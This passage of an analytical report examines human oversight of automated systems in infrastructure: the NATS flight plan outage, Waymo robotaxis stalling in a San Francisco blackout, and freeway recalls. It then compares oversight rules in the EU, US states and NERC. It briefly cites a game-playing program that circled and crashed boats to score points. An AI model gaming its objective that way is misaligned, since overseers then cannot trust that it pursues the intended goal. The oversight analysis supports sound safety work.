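FPRSA-R could have put the plan in a separate list for a person to handle and moved on to the next one instead of stopping. Seven terminals handling 60 plans an hour between them take about seven minutes per plan at each terminal, so one person could have entered this plan by hand with hours to spare.

NATS and its supplier gave the panel several reasons against this. The error had interrupted the checks that would normally remove a plan from the queue. The program could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. Messages also have to arrive in order, because an update to a flight makes no sense without the original plan.

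The panel was not persuaded, and NATS's case is weakened further by the later discovery that the 2018 version of the software did what the panel wanted. In its preliminary report, NATS also conceded that removing the message would have been better, but it defended the stop because the program could not confirm that its data was correct.

The program could address the concern about order fairly simply by holding back later messages about the same flight along with the original plan. The possibility of a wider fault is more serious, but the program could set aside individual bad plans and stop completely if it found five within ten minutes. That rate is 30 an hour, half of what staff can enter by hand. A fault in one plan out of ten would produce about 80 bad plans an hour in busy traffic and trigger the full stop in about four minutes.

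Engineers could also have put the safeguard in the message switch. If the switch had moved any plan to the pause queue after two failed attempts, the first restart at 8:59 would probably have worked. The outage would then have lasted about half an hour, well within the period that manual updates could cover.

Neither rule helps with an error the program fails to notice. If FPRSA-R had turned the duplicate name into a plausible but wrong route, there would have been no detected error to count, and the flight data system would have accepted the route. Setting items aside therefore works best with a separate check of the results, such as comparing the entry and exit times, which were both in the file.

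After the failure, NATS filtered out flight plans with the same conditions, and on the night of 18 September it installed a permanent correction to the search. The CAA has said it will work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R keeps running when unforeseen errors occur, which would be more valuable than fixing the known fault.

### Is a safe stop always right?

The case for stopping is strong when a program feeds information to air traffic controllers. Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and foresee conflicts, and a wrong route could mislead them when they have little time to notice the error. NATS's operating licence puts safety first, and NATS found no safety incidents in the air as a result of the failure.

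But the stop was safe only because controllers could still guide the aircraft already in the air, using radar, stored flight plans and updates that staff typed in. A power grid has even less room for a complete stop, because it cannot delay supply the way air traffic control can hold flights on the ground, and cutting customers off is the harm its operators are trying to avoid.

NATS acknowledges that when it reduces the risk to aircraft, risk "transfers to the situation on the ground". In August 2023, passengers slept on airport floors, and some could not reach medication packed in their suitcases. A count of incidents in the air does not include these harms. One airline representative told the panel that safety "cannot be an excuse for inefficiency".

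The panel estimates the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines paid about £65 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, about 2% of the total. An organisation that bears so little of the cost of a stop has a weak financial reason to make stops rarer or shorter. NATS replies that large liabilities could discourage it from restricting traffic when safety requires it. The panel thinks NATS's safety culture is strong enough to prevent that, and recommends stronger incentives, though not unlimited liability. Penalising a poor fallback or a slow recovery, rather than the decision to stop, would avoid some of the problem.

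NATS estimates that manual entry at 80% of the program's capacity would require about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year. One failure costing £75 million to £100 million in five years averages £15 million to £20 million a year, so on a crude calculation the extra staff would cost less than the failures. But one failure is too little evidence for estimating a rate, and NATS argues that manual entry on that scale would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified. Setting aside bad plans would have prevented nearly all the disruption at a small fraction of the cost.

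A complete stop is still the right response when nobody can tell good output from bad. If FPRSA-R had been sending controllers believable but false routes for an unknown number of flights, shutting it down within seconds would have been justified despite the cancellations. On 28 August only one route was faulty, the system had already identified it as impossible, and there were four hours in which to refer it to a person.

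## Driverless cars in a power cut: Waymo in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to cross such junctions, but sometimes only after a person confirmed that it was safe. The cars sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked traffic.

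Unlike the NATS flight plan program, Waymo's cars referred difficult cases to people. AI drives these cars, but human approval ran short that evening.

### From dark traffic lights to blocked streets

When a traffic light fails, drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars do the same but may request a "confirmation check" first. This caution makes sense because a signal that looks dark on camera may be working, and the cross traffic may have a green light.

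A car's request for help goes to a remote assistance agent, who advises the car but doesn't steer it. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services, that the car waits until an agent has dealt with its request. Waiting avoids a dangerous crossing, but the car may be stopped in a traffic lane.

The times below come from Waymo's filing, Smart Cities Dive (citing the power company), and the city's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

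| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

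For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. Waymo doesn't explain why requests rose so late. (The sun set shortly before five that day, which may have made the signals harder to recognise.)

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo points out that the stops also include ordinary delays in heavy traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company first treated the figures as confidential. Waymo released them three weeks later.

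SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled car delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more fire engines. Stalled cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven of the incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. The city cautions that its records undercount such cases and that the cars' effect is difficult to separate from the outage's.

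Emergency dispatchers could phone a Waymo hotline to have a car moved. They made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline therefore failed from the same cause as the approvals, another common-cause failure. Dispatchers had already had trouble in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. In December the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

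### Human approval as a queue

If a request takes 30 seconds, one person can answer 120 an hour. Suppose ten people serve 800 cars, and each car sends a request every 80 minutes on average. That makes 600 requests an hour, half of what the staff can answer. If the requests come at random times, fewer than 4% have to wait.

If the power then fails and each car needs confirmation after every eight minutes of driving, requests rise tenfold to 100 a minute, while the staff can still answer only 20. The queue grows until most of the fleet is standing still, then levels off because waiting cars don't send new requests.

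| Time since the power failed | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 460 | 23 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 625 | 31 minutes |
| Once the queue stops growing | 640 | 32 minutes |

A short formula gives the last row. Let *N* be the number of cars, *X* the number of requests that staff answer each minute, and *D* the minutes a car drives between requests. It takes *N*/*X* minutes to answer every car once, and the car spends *D* of those minutes driving. The rest is waiting time:

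*W* = *N*/*X* − *D* = 800/20 − 8 = 32 minutes

Doubling the staff to 20 would cut the wait to 12 minutes. Keeping up with the requests would take at least 50 people, and about 45 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is more practical. If each car needed confirmation only once every 40 minutes, the original ten people could just about keep up.

The example assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate from every moving car. On an ordinary day they have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked truck in one street and roadworks in another, so they rarely come all at once. A power cut gives every car in the area the same problem at one junction after another. Axios also reports that the outage affected mobile networks, which remote assistance depends on.

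Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats every car as independent. Answering requests in order of arrival could be a poor rule, since the car at the front of the jam might have sent its request last.

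Waymo's actual numbers don't fit the simple example well. By its own account, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they oversaw some 3,000 cars, which is about 43 cars each. At 30 seconds a request, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. If staffing was similar in December, either most requests took much longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the agents were available, or many cars sent several requests at the same junction. At five minutes a request, 70 agents could answer only 840 an hour. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or their average length, so it is impossible to tell how many more agents would have been enough.

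According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, considers this a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since Waymo could have kept cars out of the blacked-out area during the afternoon, and it took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged. But the software also required cars to wait for an answer and gave them nowhere better to wait than the road.

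The suspension stopped new rides, but cars already on the road still had to get through the dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space, so the streets did not clear at once. A kill switch for a driverless fleet therefore has to come with somewhere for the cars to go and enough working staff to get them there.

### From asking a person to letting the car decide

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when it had far fewer cars, and after the power cut it said it was adapting them to its current scale. By the end of January 2026, it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can respond sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.

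At a city hearing in March, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that with the second change, cars at dark traffic lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has replaced human approval with automated acceptance at these junctions.

The change is reasonable, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed. It would be easier to judge if Waymo published how often agents had refused a request. If they refused one in 10,000, the checks added little but delay, whereas one in 50 would mean the checks had prevented many bad crossings. An agent who confirms hundreds of nearly identical requests in an evening is also prone to automation bias. Remote advice can be wrong too. Driverless car companies say their cars would ignore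 dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

Marking a region saves people time because one decision replaces hundreds, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region. For example, if the mark stayed in place after the power came back, a car that failed to see a working red light might treat the junction as a four-way stop. The power company's outage data would be a useful check because it doesn't rely on the cars' cameras. Waymo does not explain in its filing what evidence it uses to mark a region or how it removes the mark.

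Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced the update as fleet-wide and did not describe any stages. It normally releases updates in stages. For example, it told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that it had released the fix for an earlier fault gradually over 12 days. But the first cars to get the blackout software would probably not encounter a large blackout in that time, so Waymo would have to simulate one to test it.

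It would also have to simulate the rest of the emergency. San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. SFCTA reports that Waymo has increased training for its hotline staff and now ranks problems by urgency. At the hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although the company had published the number of agents weeks before.

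### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Mistakes by the driving software caused the freeway incidents of 2026, whereas the power cut had exposed a shortage of human help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

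Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. The corrected software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected signs of one. It also allowed more remote assistance in these zones, whereas the change for dark traffic lights allowed less. This is practical because a few cars at a construction site need far less help than hundreds of cars in a blackout. Waymo began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

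The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Separately that week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

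California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway driving in every market. The order applied only to California, but Waymo's cars elsewhere could make the same mistakes. In *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists five areas with freeway service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

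On 19 November Waymo filed two safety recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had fixed the second problem with software before it filed. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and in the meantime the cars stay off freeways.

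The recall for hand signals also matters for power cuts, because police had to direct traffic at some junctions during the San Francisco outage. A car that no longer requests confirmation at a dark traffic light has to recognise an officer there by itself, since it would be wrong to treat the junction as a four-way stop while an officer is directing traffic. A realistic test of the blackout update would therefore include junctions with and without officers.

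### What Waymo's crash figures cover

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. Rivers cites a company figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the comparison is fair, the cars have prevented many injuries, and taking them all off the road because of the incidents above could easily do more harm than good.

Waymo makes the comparison itself, though its cars had driven more than 100 million miles on their own by December 2025. A greater limitation is that it compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets rather than freeways, so a good record is weak evidence about freeway construction zones. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in the crash figures, and neither would the delayed ambulance. The California restriction is therefore compatible with the crash record, since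 a car can be safer than a human driver on most trips and still handle a particular situation badly.

An average per mile also does not show how closely a fleet's errors are linked. Human drivers have different habits and experience, so their mistakes in reading a set of cones are partly independent. Waymo's cars misread cones in groups, with five cases on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. A rate of one error per million miles poses a different risk if the errors come one at a time than if they all come on the night of an earthquake.

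### One fix for every car, and one error

Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so it can correct a mistake, such as failing to stop for a school bus, in thousands of cars within two weeks. This is a great advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn the lesson separately. The table shows how Waymo handled four faults. A recall here means a formal report and a change to the software or the cars' permitted routes.

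| Fault | Recall | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on while a school bus was still stopped | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update from 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update from 16 to 29 June, but similar incidents from October |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | None by 30 November; cars stay off freeways |
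| Not staying stopped for hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update before the recall |

The school bus fault also shows how an update can spread an error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a function to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, which made the existing function dangerous. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its stop sign out.

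Waymo deployed this release broadly in mid-September, after a slow start of about four weeks. The slow start had not revealed the fault, perhaps because the first cars met few stopped school buses. The first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars on the road, and engineers identified the cause in October. No collisions resulted, but police issued 12 citations.

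The last of these citations dates from 14 November, nine days after Waymo began releasing the correction. The car involved had presumably not received it yet. A gradual release leaves the known fault in some cars for longer. When a fault could kill a child, Waymo could keep each car away from schools at certain hours until it has the new software.

Restrictions of this kind are often the best immediate response, because engineers don't need to have found a fix first. Waymo responded this way in spring 2026 to a fault involving flooded roads. According to a letter from NHTSA, every affected car had received tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April, while the final remedy was still in development. But even a restriction needs testing before it goes to every car at once. Telling cars to avoid one district sends them through another, and telling them to pull over works only if there are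 enough places to park.

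## What laws and official guidance require

Very few rules require a person to approve an AI system's action on a power grid or traffic network before it takes effect. A California bill would have required this of state agencies, but it failed in August 2026. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require that people be able to override and stop some of these systems. North American grid standards strictly control new software but barely cover its operating decisions. The most detailed advice, from a group of security agencies, is voluntary.

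### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anybody notices it. The guidance does not rule out AI that controls equipment. The American agency CISA wrote it with eight other agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States.

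If an AI system only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the process they already use for changes that engineers propose. If it updates control logic itself, operators should build in points where a person has to intervene. These could be triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

The agencies are blunter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false data. The smart-grid design of Rojas and colleagues, which leaves the arithmetic to conventional software, is one way to respect this limit. But it is hard to tell which decisions on a grid are safety decisions. Moving power off a busy line saves money on most days, but on a hot day it may also keep the wire from sagging towards a road. The guidance defines safety as physical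 safety and leaves operators to judge which decisions affect it.

Testing should begin on purpose-built test equipment, then move to more realistic systems that are not in service, with real controllers attached. The AI should go onto the live network for further tests only after that. Operators should also check whether it responds quickly enough, since a correct command that arrives late can be useless.

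The agencies also want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses. This is close to independent validation. In the earlier example of the mistyped line rating, a temperature sensor on the wire could have shown that the line was too hot, whatever the network model predicted.

Operators should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual operation. They should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output has to become before they switch back, and add AI failures to their emergency procedures. Supplier contracts should let operators turn AI features off and require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

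This is all sensible, but it lacks numbers. The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills, but they don't suggest what share of the work people should be able to take over. In the British flight plan failure, the share people could take over largely determined how bad the failure became. The agencies' worked example is also an easy one, about a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is that the company replaces equipment too early. An engineer setting limits for something like Swissgrid's Autopilot would find principles in the document but no example to adapt.

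The disclaimer states that the document imposes no requirements and that every action under it is voluntary. The document could still gain some force indirectly if a regulator or insurer used it to judge whether a company had been careful enough.

### California's approval bill

California's Senate Bill 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have gone much further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the bill applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. From July 2026, each agency would have had to put at least one trained employee in charge of oversight. A person would have had to monitor the system in real time, and to review and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out.

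The bill made an exception where prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation. The agency would instead have had to review the system's actions periodically, at intervals the bill did not set. Real-time monitoring would still have been compulsory.

Some exception was unavoidable. Caltrans, the state transportation department, has used AI in pilot areas to adjust traffic lights to the traffic. If such a system retimed each of 100 junctions every 90 seconds, it would make 4,000 changes an hour. Approving them at five seconds each would occupy at least six people doing nothing else, and they could learn little about a junction in that time.

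But the exception depended on disruption to the AI system, when it should have depended on how much harm an action can do and whether anybody can reverse it. Retiming a traffic light and opening a dam's gates might both be urgent, but opening the gates could drown people downstream. The agency's own oversight staff would also have decided whether the exception applied. They would have had to assess the system every year, including the risk of mass casualties or of property damage above $500,000, but the public would have had no right to see even the summary, so outsiders could hardly have learned how often agencies used the exception.

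The bill also covered less than its purpose suggests. Private companies deliver most of California's electricity, and Waymo is private too. The committee gives CAISO's AI pilot for maintenance requests as an example, but CAISO is a nonprofit corporation, so the bill's definition of a state agency probably did not include it.

McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to human oversight in these sectors and that this led to inconsistent safety practices. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that training and oversight cost little compared with a single accident, and that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". The committee's analysis also raises a concern about AI that pursues the wrong goal. It cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points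 than finishing the race.

A person asked to approve that plan would surely refuse it, so the boat example is a weak argument for human approval in general. The errors that matter most look reasonable, and people in experiments often accepted such errors.

Industry groups led by TechNet opposed the bill, but mainly because of a different part, an incident reporting system proposed in an earlier version. TechNet objected that companies would have to hand over confidential data, that strict deadlines would force them to report before they understood what had happened, and that it was unclear who had to report. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system, and the committee thought this met the opponents' main concern.

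The objection to the deadlines was fair, but McNerney could have met it by lengthening them instead of dropping incident reports, which were the best evidence on whether human approval was preventing harm. The opponents' published arguments barely addressed the approval rule itself. The practical case against the rule is the queue of cars left waiting during San Francisco's power cut.

LegiScan's *CA SB833* records that the bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 in June 2025 and an Assembly committee 15 to 0 in July. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state. That committee postponed a hearing in August 2025 and, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*, held the bill on 13 August 2026. This in effect killed the bill, because the two-year legislative session closed at the end of that month.

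### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Those listed in Annex III include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

The explanatory notes at the start of the Act narrow this. They describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or the people around it, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. By that standard, an AI system that disconnects an overheating transformer would almost certainly be high-risk, and one that forecasts electricity demand for traders would not.

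Many control-room tools are borderline cases. A program that chooses substation layouts is part of ordinary operation, which suggests it is not a safety component, but a bad layout can cause an outage, which suggests it is. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it only prepares a decision that people then make. A supplier could claim this exemption for an advisory tool. The claim would be weaker if operators nearly always followed the advice, because the tool would then be making most of the decisions in practice.

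Rail and air traffic control are not on that list. They have their own European safety laws, and for products under those laws the AI Act mostly just requires the European Commission to take the Act's provisions into account when it writes new rules. The oversight duties therefore probably do not apply directly to a train dispatching assistant like the one at DB InfraGO. They also do not apply to Swissgrid's use of the Autopilot in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

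### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly, while staying aware of automation bias
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

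The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action on a grid. It requires such approval only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must confirm a match before anybody acts on it. A system that balances supply and demand automatically could comply if trained staff watched it and could stop it. That seems about right for balancing, but it may be too little for an AI system that switches substations by itself, because relays can disconnect overloaded lines before anybody can stop the system.

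Stopping an AI system does not always leave it in a "safe state", as Waymo's stalled cars showed. On a grid, stopping the AI is safe only if something else takes over its work. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this, but it does not set a minimum for what the backup must handle.

Suppliers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, against measures they have defined beforehand. Suppliers of AI for electricity supply can carry out the official conformity assessment themselves. The system must log events automatically, and the supplier and the user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must also report serious incidents, within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Oddly, a literal reading of "irreversibly" could exclude a day-long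 blackout.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws.

The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The lack of standards is a particular problem for control systems because, as CISA and its partner agencies point out, existing AI standards mostly suit office computing. But the delay also means that a grid operator could install a system in 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14, because a system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.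 How long the exemption lasts will depend on whether regulators treat a newly trained model as a significant change.

### What North American grid standards control

NERC's standards bind the companies that run the North American grid, which can be fined for breaking them. The most relevant is CIP-010, which deals with configuration changes. It covers control-centre, power-station and substation computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. The full set of duties applies to the most important of these computers.

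For each computer or group of computers, the company keeps a baseline, a record of the operating system or firmware, the installed software with its version, the open network ports and the security patches. CIP-010 sets out what has to happen when somebody wants to change any of these:

1. The company authorises the change and documents it.
2. Before the change, staff work out which security controls it could affect. They also verify that new software comes from the right source and that nobody has altered it.
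3. At the most important control centres, they first try the change in a test environment, or in live operation in a way that limits the harm.
4. After the change, they confirm that the security controls still work, and record the result.
5. They update the baseline within 30 days.

At those control centres, staff also have to look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

An AI system's operating decision almost certainly does not count as a change under CIP-010, because opening a breaker, for example, changes nothing in the baseline. The baseline also stays the same when the AI raises a relay's threshold or somebody enters a new line rating in the network model. Of the four kinds of change that can reach a control system, CIP-010 clearly covers only software changes.

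Installing the AI, or a new version of it, does count if it runs on one of the covered computers. A tool that plans the next day, as GridOptions does, may not meet the 15-minute test and so could fall outside the rule. A model that runs in a supplier's cloud could also fall outside it, because the supplier can replace the model without changing anything on the utility's computers.

The required tests also show only whether access restrictions, logging and other security controls still work. They don't measure the quality of the AI's decisions. A new version could come from the right supplier, arrive unaltered, leave every security control intact and pass the tests, yet misjudge solar output every time the clouds clear.

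Other NERC standards are based on the assumption that people make the decisions. Control room staff in key positions must hold a certificate, and NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. The rule on three-way communication depends on that definition. A command that software sends by itself doesn't clearly fit it, so neither the rules for software nor the rules for people clearly cover the command. The grid company is still responsible for the outcome. If the command pushes power flows past a limit, the company must bring them back in time, just as if an operator had made the mistake.

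This division made sense when the only automatic systems were relays and simple controllers, whose behaviour engineers could work out from their settings. NERC examined AI systems in a 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, which is not binding. In September 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, proposed to approve revised cybersecurity standards, including CIP-010. The revisions adapt the standards to virtual machines, which let one physical computer do the work of several. Because they concern where software runs, they would not close the gap for AI decisions.

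### Montana's risk policy

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 (Senate Bill 212) is one of the few American laws that cover AI systems controlling infrastructure. The act mainly limits the government's power to restrict how people use computers, but one section applies to critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. Whoever deploys the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one NIST publishes for AI. A plan already prepared under federal rules meets this requirement.

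The original bill also required the ability to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law appears to require only the policy, which the company may write after the AI has gone into service.

The law may still lead companies to include a shutdown mechanism. NIST's framework calls for a way to override or deactivate an AI system that does not perform as intended, so a policy that followed it closely would include one. But the law only requires companies to consider the framework. A company could consider that part, decide that the AI was reliable enough without a shutdown mechanism, and still comply.

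### The rules side by side

| | Binding? | Human approval of actions | Shutdown | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | No | Before critical actions, as advice | Return to conventional or manual operation | Outside live operation first | Inputs, outputs and times of AI decisions |
| California SB 833 | Never became law | Before, or periodic review afterwards if too disruptive | None specified | Yearly assessment by the agency's own staff | Yearly summary, closed to the public |
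| EU AI Act | From December 2027 for the Annex III list | Not required; people must be able to override | Stop button or similar | By the supplier before sale | Automatic logs for at least six months |
| NERC CIP-010 | Yes | Before software changes only | None specified | Security controls, by the company | Proof of compliance for three years |
| Montana SB 212 | Yes | Not required | None explicit | None specified | A written risk policy |

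None of the five requires anyone outside the operator and its suppliers to test whether the AI makes good decisions. A supplier that tests its own product is likely to repeat its own assumptions, although an outside assessor can also miss problems, as happened on the Cambrian Coast line.

The rules also require only that a way to stop the AI exists. Requiring staff to use it in regular drills, and to do the AI's work for an hour, would reveal more about how well it works than a description in a risk policy.

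### What audits can find out

Regulators are still asking where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into the use of AI by electric, gas and water utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls the inquiry an audit. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. The regulators are concerned about invented answers, wrong configurations, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. They will compare the policies with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance, so voluntary guidance may come to matter in New York.

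Most uses reported so far are outside the control room. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, mentions customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. Other utilities use AI to predict outages or analyse drone pictures of trees near power lines. A full inventory would be useful if it separated tools like these from any that send commands.

The accuracy of an inventory, though, depends on how well respondents understand the question. California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied reported none. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this difficult to reconcile with the growing use of AI in state infrastructure. The definition may partly explain the result. It covers decisions with a legal or similar effect on people,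 such as access to housing or credit, so an agency that used AI to control traffic lights could truthfully answer no.

Even when a utility is known to use AI, it may be unclear what the AI did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is plausible, but it is one person's judgement rather than the result of an audit, so it does not establish how common the problem is. Wilden also reports that output nobody can audit is one of the things holding back wider use of AI.

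The first two parts of the expert's list mostly require keeping the right data. To reconstruct the breaker command in the first example, an investigator would need the state estimate and line ratings at that moment, the versions of the AI and the gate, the proposal, the gate's result, the name of anyone who approved it and a reading of the breaker's position afterwards. These records are easy to store. If each takes 5 megabytes and the AI proposes 1,000 changes a day, a year's records take less than 2 terabytes and fit on one ordinary disk.

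CISA and its partners add that the AI should have its own identity in the log, separate from any person or ordinary program. Amazon employees, by contrast, described an AI tool that had the same permissions as the engineer using it. If the tool also acts under the engineer's name, the log cannot show which of them deleted something.

Explaining why is harder, and the agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for control systems. But a gate made of conventional software gives the same result for the same input. If the utility has saved that input, an investigator can rerun the gate and see exactly why it accepted the command, even if nobody can explain why the AI proposed it. In the example, the rerun would show a comparison with 1,200 amperes, and someone could then ask where that figure came from.

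A regulator could test this by choosing 20 past AI decisions at random and asking the utility to reconstruct each one. If the utility could not do so for one decision in ten, the sample would include at least one such decision about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The test would take a few days and reveal more than reading the utility's written policies.

The utility would also need to keep the records long enough. The wrong transformer ratings at American Electric Power, which involved no AI, went unnoticed for two years. Under the EU's six-month minimum, a company could have deleted the logs from the first 18 months by the time anyone found the error.
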